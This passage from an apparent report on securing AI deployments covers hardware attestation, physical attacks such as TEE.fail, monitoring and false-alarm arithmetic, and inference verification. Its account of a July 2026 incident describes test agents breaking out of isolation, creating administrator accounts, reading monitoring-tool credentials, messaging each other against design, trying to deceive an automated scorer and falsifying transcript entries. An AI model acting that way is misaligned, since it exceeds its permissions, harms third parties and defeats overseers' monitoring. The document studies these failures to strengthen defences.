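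On a rented server, the operator's software runs underneath the customer's virtual machine and can normally read its memory. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt that memory and block the operator's software from accessing it. They also hash the virtual machine's initial contents, so the customer can check them without needing to know what else the operator has installed.

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators encrypt traffic to and from the main processor but hold the weights unencrypted in their own memory. The weights stay unencrypted because the chip reads them constantly, and decrypting them every time would slow it down too much. Access rules keep unauthorised programs out of that memory.

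The signed report lists the hashes, the firmware versions and some settings, and includes a little data from whoever requested the report. A chain of certificates connects the chip's key to its manufacturer. A program called the verifier checks the signature and compares the report's contents with the values it expects. The model owner, the customer or an outside company can run the verifier.

### Sending weights to a rented accelerator

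Suppose a model owner wants to run her model on a rented server without letting the operator copy it. She encrypts the weights, uploads them and keeps the decryption key on her own premises. She also prepares the virtual machine that will run the model and records the hash it should produce.

The operator starts the virtual machine, which asks the accelerator for its own signed report and sets up an encrypted connection to it. The virtual machine then creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It requests a report from the processor that covers the public key and a random number the owner has just sent. Her verifier makes six checks:

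| Check | What the operator could do without it |
|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the chip maker | Invent a report |
| The report contains her random number | Reuse a report from before an intrusion |
| The virtual machine has the expected hash | Run a version that copies the weights |
| The firmware is recent and debugging is off | Exploit a known flaw or read memory through the debugger |
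| The accelerator's report is valid | Send the weights to an unprotected accelerator |
| The report covers the virtual machine's public key | Pass on a genuine report with a different key |

The owner sends the decryption key, encrypted with the virtual machine's public key, only if all six checks succeed. The virtual machine can then decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerator. If the operator had changed one line of the software, the hash would have differed and the owner would not have sent the key.

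A customer can use attestation too. If the virtual machine loads only weights with a particular hash, the attestation report also indicates which model is running. To confirm that this is the model the testers examined, the customer needs that model's hash, which the developer can publish without revealing the weights. Where the hardware doesn't support attestation, software checks on the model's answers are an alternative.

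### Who and what the customer still has to trust

Attestation replaces some of the trust in the operator with trust in the chip maker. The maker designs the root of trust and certifies the signing keys, so it could certify a false key, perhaps because a government ordered it to.

The firmware may also have flaws. In January 2026 researchers at the German security institute CISPA published StackWarp, an attack in which the operator's software interferes with calculations inside a virtual machine protected by an AMD processor. AMD released a fix, and a verifier can reject reports from older firmware, but only if its list of acceptable versions is up to date.

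The main processor needs protection even when the accelerator does nearly all the computation. The virtual machine on that processor checks the accelerator's report and sends it the weights, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protection can send the weights to an unprotected accelerator instead. Jain and colleagues add that the protection has to cover every machine that runs the model. If a model runs across eight servers, one unprotected server can expose its share of the weights and the data passing through it.

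Finally, a matching hash shows that the expected program is running, not that the program is safe. A program that writes every prompt to a log the operator can read will still produce a matching hash. Unless someone other than the operator examines the code, customers will again be relying on the operator's word.

### What the protection costs in speed

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100. The loss shrank as the accelerator handled longer inputs and more requests at once. An operator that needed 1,000 accelerators without protection would therefore need about 42 to 87 more with it. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found a loss below 7 percent for typical queries and close to zero for the largest models. Some of that team worked for Phala, which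 sells confidential computing, but their result agrees well with the first.

Most of the slowdown from confidential computing comes from encrypting data moving to and from the accelerator. A large model does more calculation for each byte it receives, so it loses proportionally less time. Services that keep moving weights or cached conversations between the main memory and the accelerator lose more. Tan and colleagues' *PipeLLM* (2024), a system designed to hide this delay, still lost up to 19.6 percent of throughput. NVIDIA claims that its newer Blackwell chips run at nearly the same speed with protection as without.

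Jain and colleagues cite earlier estimates that confidential computing increases latency, the time a user waits, by 10 to 20 percent. They believe most inference still runs without confidential computing, and they blame this delay. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. Implementing confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and developing a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth.

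### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designs the chips, runs the servers and writes the software, so the system relies on public evidence, rather than an independent chip maker, as a check on the company.

Before a server leaves the factory, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components, seals it and activates a tamper switch. Staff check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys tied to that server's Secure Enclave, the chip's root of trust. The server has no remote login for administrators and runs only code that Apple has signed. It deletes each request after answering. At every restart it creates a new key for its storage, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

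The user's device checks the certificates and attestations of several servers, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Another company's relay hides the device's internet address from Apple. A one-time credential proves that the request comes from a valid user without identifying her. These measures are meant to stop an attacker who has taken over one server from steering a chosen person's requests to it. If one server in 20,000 were compromised and each request went to a single server at random, someone who sent 1,000 requests would have about a 5 percent chance that at least one was exposed. An attacker who could steer her requests to the compromised server could read all of them.

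Apple also records the hash of every production software release in a public log. Apple can add entries but can't secretly change or remove old ones, because cryptographic hashes link the entries. Devices send data only to servers whose software appears in the log. To run a version that spied on one customer, Apple would have to publish an entry for it, or that customer's device wouldn't connect.

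A log entry contains only a hash, so researchers also need the software. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it. Since October 2024, researchers have been able to run these images in a virtual environment on a Mac, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. But it has released the source code for only some components. A subtle weakness could go unnoticed for months, and the log would list the flawed version like any other.

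### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google and Meta announced similar services in 2025. Google's service supports features on its Pixel phones. Meta's can summarise WhatsApp messages, which Meta otherwise can't read because only the people in a conversation hold the encryption keys.

| Service | Hardware | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips | Researchers' tests of the published software |
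| Google Private AI Compute | Google's own accelerators, with AMD processors | An audit by the security company NCC Group |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors and NVIDIA accelerators | A log of software hashes kept by another company |

Because Meta buys its chips from other companies, it can't certify a false signing key by itself. Google makes its own accelerators and controls more of the system. NCC Group concluded that Google had done well at limiting the risk that users' data would be exposed, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. This exception matters most to customers who distrust the operator itself, not just individual employees.

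Anthropic's published designs include a white paper with Pattern Labs, which covers both accelerators with built-in protection and those that need a protected main processor to shield them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) proposes keeping customers' data encrypted until it reaches a small trusted program close to the accelerator. These documents help engineers find weak points, but a customer can't use them to check the server that processes her requests.

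### Physical attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, three research projects defeated the confidential computing protection on servers from Intel and AMD. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Type of memory | What the researchers showed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Reading and changing data protected by Intel, and defeating attestation on AMD | About $50 |
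| WireTap | DDR4 | Extracting an Intel attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Extracting secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and forging Intel attestation reports | Under $1,000 |

De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues built the board for Battering RAM. The board behaves normally while the machine starts and passes its checks, then redirects some memory accesses.

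Teams led from Georgia Tech and Purdue University carried out the other two attacks by watching encrypted data travel between the processor and the memory. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value. The researchers couldn't read the values directly, but they could see when one repeated, and they used these patterns to work out secret keys. Encryption that produced a different value each time would reveal less, but it would need more memory and run more slowly.

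A stolen attestation key does more damage than data stolen from one server, because the thief can use it to sign a report for an unprotected machine anywhere. In the example of the rented server, the forged report would contain a valid signature, the expected hash and the model owner's own random number, so it would pass verification and she would send the thief her decryption key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues also used forged reports in TEE.fail to get around NVIDIA's confidential computing. They didn't have to break into the accelerator, because trust in it depends on the main processor's attestation.

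These attacks all require someone to open a server, and TEE.fail also requires administrator control of it. RAND's weakest class of attacker could afford the equipment but would lack the necessary skill and access. An insider has a large advantage in carrying out these attacks.

Jain and colleagues warn that hardware probing could also recover weights from an accelerator's memory. That memory sits in the same package as the chip, so an interposer made for ordinary memory modules won't fit. Their defence scatters the weights across memory so that a raw copy makes no sense without a secret map. They aim to make theft more expensive, not impossible, and do not consider attackers who control the server's operating system.

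### Who has physical access in a cloud

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA replied that physical attacks such as TEE.fail are outside their products' threat models, and AMD said it planned no fix. That position would be reasonable for a bank that runs protected servers in its own locked building. But a cloud operator has physical access to the servers, and many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator.

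| Attacker | Could fit an interposer? | Does the protection help? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker in the management zone | No | Yes |
| Administrator who works remotely | No | Yes |
| Technician in the server hall | Yes, if nobody is watching | Only together with physical controls |
| The operator itself, or a state that can command it | Yes | Little |
| Outsider with his own server | Yes, on that server | Only if the verifier rejects unknown machines |

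Confidential computing is still worth having, because far more attackers work remotely than enter the building. It also means that customers no longer have to trust every administrator with access to the server, and rely mainly on nobody tampering with the hardware. Cameras, sealed racks and the SL5 standard's rule of working in pairs make tampering harder, but the operator runs those controls, and no signed report from the chip can show whether they work.

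An outsider who uses their own server is easier to stop. A verifier can keep a list of the chips installed in a particular data centre and reject attestation reports from any other chip, much as Apple's devices accept only servers with Apple's certificates. But if someone extracts a key from a listed machine, reports signed with that key will pass until the operator notices and removes the machine from the list.

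### The November 2026 results on encryption

An attacker who could forge the chip maker's signature wouldn't need a circuit board to fake an attestation. In November 2026, claims spread on social media that AI had broken RSA, one of the most widely used methods for encryption and signatures. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that this was false.

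On 30 November Anthropic published the papers behind the rumours, four studies of lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. An unreleased Claude model had found the results. Two new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattice problems that cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. Both standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. One of the papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

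The best primary source on its significance is CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG is a group of independent cryptographers, several of whom received the results two weeks before publication. It gives the running time as *n* to a power that grows with log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured part of the lattice. For very large *n*, this is far faster than earlier attacks. Invented numbers show why it may still be useless in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ *n*)²:

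| *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by using more parts. CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even their smallest versions, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether they can make it a threat to the standards.

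The proofs also need more checking. Anthropic published computer-verifiable versions, but Martin notes that only AI models had compared these with the papers and that human mathematicians had not yet checked the proofs independently. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

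Anthropic's lattice cryptography results do not let anyone forge an attestation report from the Intel, AMD or NVIDIA hardware described here. Those reports carry elliptic-curve signatures, and Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* points out that the results affect neither elliptic curves nor RSA. They could matter more for later systems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reports that some systems have begun to sign software and certificates with ML-DSA, and advises their operators to change nothing for now.

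Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the US Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat, and didn't name the methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. The NSA also told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved algorithms, including some that companies widely use to sign software, but didn't say that anyone had broken them.

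Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing. He called the matter "a big deal" but wouldn't describe it fully yet, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The published results don't break today's attestation signatures, but outsiders can't tell whether the undisclosed results do.

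A large enough quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures on attestation reports. This would compromise future checks, but not a check that accepted a genuine report in 2026. Recorded traffic is more exposed. If the model owner protects her decryption key with elliptic curves alone, someone who stores the key exchange and the encrypted weights today might be able to decrypt both years later. The model may be obsolete by then, but a patient's medical history in recorded traffic may still be sensitive.

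CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods and combining schemes based on different mathematics. An attestation report could, for example, carry two signatures, so that a forger has to break both schemes. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies must adopt post-quantum signatures for their most important systems by the end of 2031. Attestation may be slow to follow because the signing key and start-up code are part of the chip. If a firmware update can't add a new signature method, the operator has to replace the processor.

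## What monitoring records and how alerts are judged

An attestation report only identifies the program that a machine started. Operators use monitoring to find out what happens next, such as an administrator copying a file at 3 a.m. or an AI agent trying a password it found online. Their machines record what people and programs do, and software and staff search those records for signs of an attack.

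### Records from each zone

Few records prove an attack by themselves. For each kind of record, the table gives a possible sign of attack and a harmless event that would look the same.

| Zone | Record | Possible sign of attack | Harmless event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Logins | A login from an unfamiliar country | An employee on holiday |
| Access | Queries and answers | Thousands of similar prompts in an hour | A customer testing a new product |
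| Access | Outgoing traffic | A large transfer to a new address | A new backup site |
| Data storage | Reads of weight files | A read by an account that has never opened them | An engineer who has changed teams |
| Computing | Accelerator load | Busy chips with no scheduled job | A crashed program that still occupies them |
| Computing | Actions of AI agents | Commands unrelated to the task | An agent looking for a missing file |
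| Management | Privilege changes | A new administrator account | A new member of staff |
| Management | Firmware state | A hash that matches no official release | An update that nobody added to the list |

Guo and Tomlinson treat the AI gateway as a chokepoint that operators should monitor closely wherever it runs. At the data transfer nodes, operators can count bytes even when the data are encrypted, so a terabyte of weights is hard to miss. Smaller thefts are harder to notice. AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, and OpenAI says one private dataset they downloaded was 731 megabytes. That is about 1.5 percent of the 50-gigabyte daily egress limit in the earlier example.

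In the storage zone, operators can record who opened which version of a model and when. Guo and Tomlinson want these records used to spot unusual access and to document where a model came from. Weight files are well suited to monitoring because few accounts have a reason to read them.

The computing zone is the hardest to monitor. Ordinary security tools inspect traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but during training most traffic runs between accelerators inside it. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that accelerator networks have no points where a tool could inspect this traffic. Operators can still watch indirect signs such as load and power draw. These may reveal a hidden job, but they are unlikely to reveal file copying, which barely uses the accelerators.

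Privilege changes in the management zone are rare, so each one deserves attention. OpenAI's timeline of the July incident shows that its agents created two administrator accounts on a shared software service on 26 June. Responders found evidence of an unauthorised account nine days later, while investigating why the service had gone down.

Unlike human intruders, AI agents leave a transcript of their commands, the results, and often their chain of thought (the reasoning they write out before acting). An investigator can therefore sometimes read why an agent did something as well as what it did.

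### From a record to a response

The security operations centre collects the records in one place because an attack may be visible only when they are combined. For example, an engineer might log in from a new laptop, open a checkpoint she has never used, and start a large transfer. Each event has an innocent explanation, but software that detects all three within an hour can raise an alert.

An analyst then looks for a harmless cause. He might phone the engineer, check whether her manager approved the transfer, and search for the same laptop elsewhere in the records. If he finds no harmless cause, responders disable the account, cut off the affected machines and stop the transfer. They also copy the evidence before cleaning anything, because wiping a machine erases the traces of how the intruder got in.

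Stopping a training run is a more expensive decision. If 20,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each, pausing for a day over a false alarm wastes $960,000. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates such decisions. It recommends that operators prepare response plans for events such as weight theft and checkpoint tampering, for which the industry doesn't yet have common terms.

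*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes similar gaps reported by practitioners. Security is one of its six categories of monitoring, and others cover matters such as whether a system still works as intended and complies with the law. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. Another didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw. Others asked for common monitoring standards across providers. The report collects opinions, so it can't show how often these gaps lead to missed attacks. However, the Hugging Face breach, a year after the 2025 workshops, involved several of the same problems.

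### Logs that an intruder cannot rewrite

An intruder with administrator rights on a server can usually delete that server's logs. Operators therefore send each record immediately to a separate system, using credentials that let the server add entries but not change or delete them. The log system needs its own administrators, because a single stolen login could otherwise give an intruder control of both systems.

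Hashes can also link the entries, as in Apple's public log, so an intruder would have to recompute the rest of the chain to hide a change. If the operator regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider, even a recomputed chain will not match the outsider's copy.

Monitoring tools are also a target. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to switch sensors off or send them false data.

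A protected log can still contain false entries. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the breach. It found false entries in roughly 7 percent of them, where the transcript showed a different command from the one that had run. METR found only small and obvious experiments of this kind, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means only that nobody altered the logs after the machines wrote them.

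Recording the same action in two places helps with this problem. If the transcript shows one command and a sensor on the host machine shows another, the mismatch is a reason for an alert. OpenAI has been adding such sensors since the incident.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 99 percent of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the harmless ones.

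Real alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,000

Share of alerts that are real: 99 ÷ 1,099 ≈ 9 percent

As with the scanner for backdoored models, most alerts are false because harmless cases outnumber hostile ones, here by about 100,000 to one. Checking every alert at ten minutes each would take 183 hours a day, or the work of 23 analysts. Catching the one hostile request that the detector misses would hardly change the share of alerts that are genuine, which is 9 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.001 percent would raise that share to about 50 percent.

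A second signal can have a similar effect. Suppose that the service also checks each account's payment details against those of accounts it has closed for abuse. This check recognises 90 percent of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, so it would be useless alone. But if it is independent of the detector, each signal multiplies the odds that a request is hostile by its detection rate divided by its false-positive rate:

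Before any signal: 100 to 9,999,900, or about 1 to 100,000

After the detector: × (0.99 ÷ 0.0001) = × 9,900, or about 1 to 10

After the payment check: × (0.90 ÷ 0.01) = × 90, or about 9 to 1

The result depends on how the operator combines the signals and on whether they really are independent.

| When the service raises an alert | Hostile requests caught | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
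|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags the request | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Both signals flag it | 89 | 10 | 90% |
| Either signal flags it | Almost 100 | 101,000 | 0.1% |
| Both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first's false alerts | 89 | 500 | 15% |

Requiring both signals reduces the analysts' work to about 99 alerts a day but misses ten more hostile requests. The last row shows the risk of counting similar signals twice. For example, a security researcher who asks about malware and pays through a reseller may trigger both checks for innocent reasons.

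An operator can also judge accounts instead of single requests. If every account sends 20 requests a day, the 100 hostile requests come from five accounts, and all five would almost certainly trigger at least two alerts. Only about one of the 500,000 or so honest accounts would do so by chance. In practice the number would be higher, because an honest customer's requests resemble each other. Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts, as the companies accused of distillation did.

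A high share of false alarms is easier to manage when there are few alerts. Suppose people and programs read the weight files 1,000 times a day, and one read in 100,000 is hostile. With the same detector, still only 9 percent of alerts would be real, but there would be only about one alert every nine days, so staff could spend a whole day on each.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

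OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can attack software with a known flaw. The test was supposed to run in isolation from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that it uses for customers, so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff and tools had noticed related activity well before that:

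| Date in 2026 | What they noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent exchanging messages with others, and forbidden internet access | Leaders responsible for detection still didn't know about the messages in early July |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An alert after a shared software service failed | Responders found an unauthorised administrator, rebuilt the service and let tests resume on 7 July |
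| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of identities | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better sensors would have helped only with the signs it missed. On 27 June, the tool worked and the responders correctly identified the source. They also discovered that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages, but this finding didn't reach the leaders in charge of detection.

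A hacking test constantly produces activity that looks like hacking, so most alerts about it will be harmless. This base-rate problem makes the decision to continue easier to understand. Tracing the alert to a test explained why the activity looked hostile, but it didn't show that the activity was staying inside the test.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent had explored what it could do and behaved somewhat cautiously. Such caution makes detection harder, because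 errors and sudden bursts of activity trigger many alarms.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later came from other agents' activity against OpenAI's internal systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face. By then, more than eight days had passed since the agents attacking Hugging Face first obtained secrets from its servers.

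The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. Each company had recorded part of the attack, but neither could identify the whole of it from its own records.

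### More records than anyone can read

OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

There was too much evidence for anyone to read in full, as many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average were 5 million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words, one transcript would take about 250 hours to read, and 1,300 would take more than 160 working years. METR therefore relied heavily on AI agents to search them. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

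The analysis agents created new doubts about the findings. They overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their work but wasn't confident that it would have caught any.

The records were also incomplete because resets of the agents' machines had erased parts of many transcripts. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when they happened. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions to test those estimates. METR believes it had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

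Even extensive records were open to different interpretations. OpenAI reports that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

METR's independence had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says the cuts, which are not marked in the report, removed nothing important to its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its investigation. The account of how staff handled the alerts in June and July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which had advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike check its key findings.

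### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI had mostly used automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions for internal coding, but has since extended it to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

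The company is also setting traps that no legitimate program should touch, and automatically testing whether its alarms still work. A new protocol will define which behaviour staff must report and who may stop a test. OpenAI found that behaviour like its agents' doesn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Rao and colleagues heard about similar confusion over reporting in their workshops.

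OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But it is easy to build a monitor that catches an attack whose details are already known. A monitor that flagged every test would also have caught this one, so the claim means little without the number of harmless tests OpenAI's monitoring would have flagged in the same week. This kind of monitoring also depends on agents continuing to write down their intentions. METR found that these agents tried to falsify their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, though later models might behave differently.

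Whether any model has ever solved a task may be a useful, easy-to-check additional signal. In OpenAI's data, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. This group made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Staff could watch the unsolved tasks more closely or remove the impossible ones.

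In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The period from April to July is much longer than OpenAI's eight days, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's monitoring was worse, because the period ends with disclosure instead of detection.

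### Screening prompts without reading them

OpenAI could search its agents' transcripts freely because they came from its own tests, but operators can't search customers' prompts as freely. Guo and Tomlinson recommend both logging prompts and using confidential computing, which can prevent an operator from reading prompts and therefore from screening them for attacks. They expect operators to find a balance but don't explain how to combine the two.

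Rao and colleagues list possible harm to privacy as one of the barriers to monitoring. They cite earlier work on a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", in which more detailed monitoring reveals more about the system's users. Even with names removed, the times and details of someone's activity may be enough to identify them. The law may also prevent companies from sharing logs with outside investigators, because the logs contain personal data.

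One compromise is to run the detector inside the hardware-protected area and show staff only the prompts it flags. In the example of 10 million requests, this would keep more than 99.98 percent of prompts private. Staff would still read about 1,000 harmless prompts a day, some probably about illness or crime, because detectors look for those subjects. Requiring two independent signals would reduce that number to about ten.

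The operator could instead keep even flagged prompts hidden and let the software refuse them automatically. Staff then couldn't tell a real alert from a false one, and a customer who complained about a refusal would have to show them the prompt. As with any protected program, someone other than the operator would also need to inspect the detector's code. Publishing the code would make that easy, but would also let attackers practise against the detector until they found a prompt it didn't flag.

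Summaries expose less of users' conversations. An operator might look only at topics that appear in at least 1,000 conversations, which would reveal a new kind of misuse once it became common but would miss a campaign of 100 requests. Metadata, such as the number and timing of requests, can reveal mass copying of a model's answers without anyone reading those answers, but it can't distinguish a dangerous question from a harmless one of the same length.

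Deleting logs early protects customers' data from later theft but also limits what investigators can reconstruct. OpenAI's agents wrote their first known file to the shared service on 20 April, 91 days before the company connected them to the breach. Logs kept for 30 days would have reached back only to 20 June, so the signs from May would have been lost. Those were internal records with no customer's privacy at stake, but an attacker using a public service could also act over several months.

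Some customers can do the screening themselves. A bank could check its employees' prompts on its own servers, then send them to a model whose use the operator can't observe. This protects against a careless or dishonest employee, but not against a malicious customer. Operators can therefore reserve unmonitored access for customers they have vetted, although an intruder who steals such a customer's key also avoids the operator's monitoring.

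## Checking that an answer came from the declared model

Customers can't tell from an answer's text which model wrote it, or whether an intruder has hidden stolen data in the wording. Inference verification checks both by recomputing answers with a trusted copy of the model and looking for differences. It doesn't rely on hardware attestation.

Even honest providers can make mistakes when serving a model, which is reason enough to check their answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. When several companies served the open model Kimi K2, some of their versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version in how they used tools. At Anthropic, a bug that stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens went unnoticed for weeks, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply.

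### Recomputing a sample of answers

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software then picks one partly at random. A starting value called the seed determines all the random numbers. Without the seed, a checker can only judge whether an answer is plausible, and many are. Once the seed is fixed, the software could usually have picked only one token.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence based on this fact, against an intruder who controls an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. The gateway logs each prompt and answer along with the seed, the model release and the software version. A server isolated from the inference server then recomputes a random sample of the log with trusted copies of the model and software.

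The checking server estimates the probability that an honest server with that seed would have produced each token. Tokens above a threshold count as safe. A token below the threshold is "suspicious", or "dangerous" if it also falls outside the model's highest-scoring choices (the top eight in the main results). Security staff investigate large deviations.

Recomputing an answer is faster than generating it. The checker already has the finished answer, so it can put the whole text through the model once and examine every position in parallel, instead of reloading the weights for each token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a checker can process three to ten times as many tokens in the same time this way. Using the original text also prevents one difference from affecting the rest of the comparison. If the original answer said "take it with food" and the checker would have chosen "after"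 instead of "with", a newly generated answer would continue differently from that word on.

Checking a sample of messages is enough because the sample size needed depends on the share of messages that hide data, not on total traffic. If one message in 100 hides data, a random sample of 460 will include at least one such message with 99 percent probability. Finding at least 100 with the same probability takes a sample of 12,460. The intruder must not be able to predict which messages will be checked, or he could hide his data in the others.

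### Why honest servers disagree

Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds another 4 and again gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Accelerators add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are handling together. The differences are tiny, so they usually change which token the model picks only when two tokens are almost tied.

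Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and that where a token differed, there were typically only two or three alternatives. One early difference can still change the rest of the answer. In an experiment they cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

### How much data an intruder could hide

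An intruder can avoid detection only by staying within these normal differences. If the checker would accept only one token at a position, the intruder can hide no data there. A choice of two acceptable tokens can hide one bit, and a choice of four can hide two. Rinberg and colleagues added up this capacity for four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. No method of encoding the data can exceed this total. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the total was below 0.5 percent of the information that unchecked answers could carry.

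They apply this to a model with one terabyte of weights and a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes (GB) a day:

Without checking: 1,000 GB ÷ 1,000 GB a day = 1 day

With checking: 1,000 GB ÷ (0.005 × 1,000 GB a day) = 200 days

Because the ceiling is below 0.5 percent, the theft would take more than 200 days. Under the egress limit of 50 GB a day in the earlier example, the same theft would take 4,000 days instead of 20, if answers are the only way out.

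### False alarms over many answers

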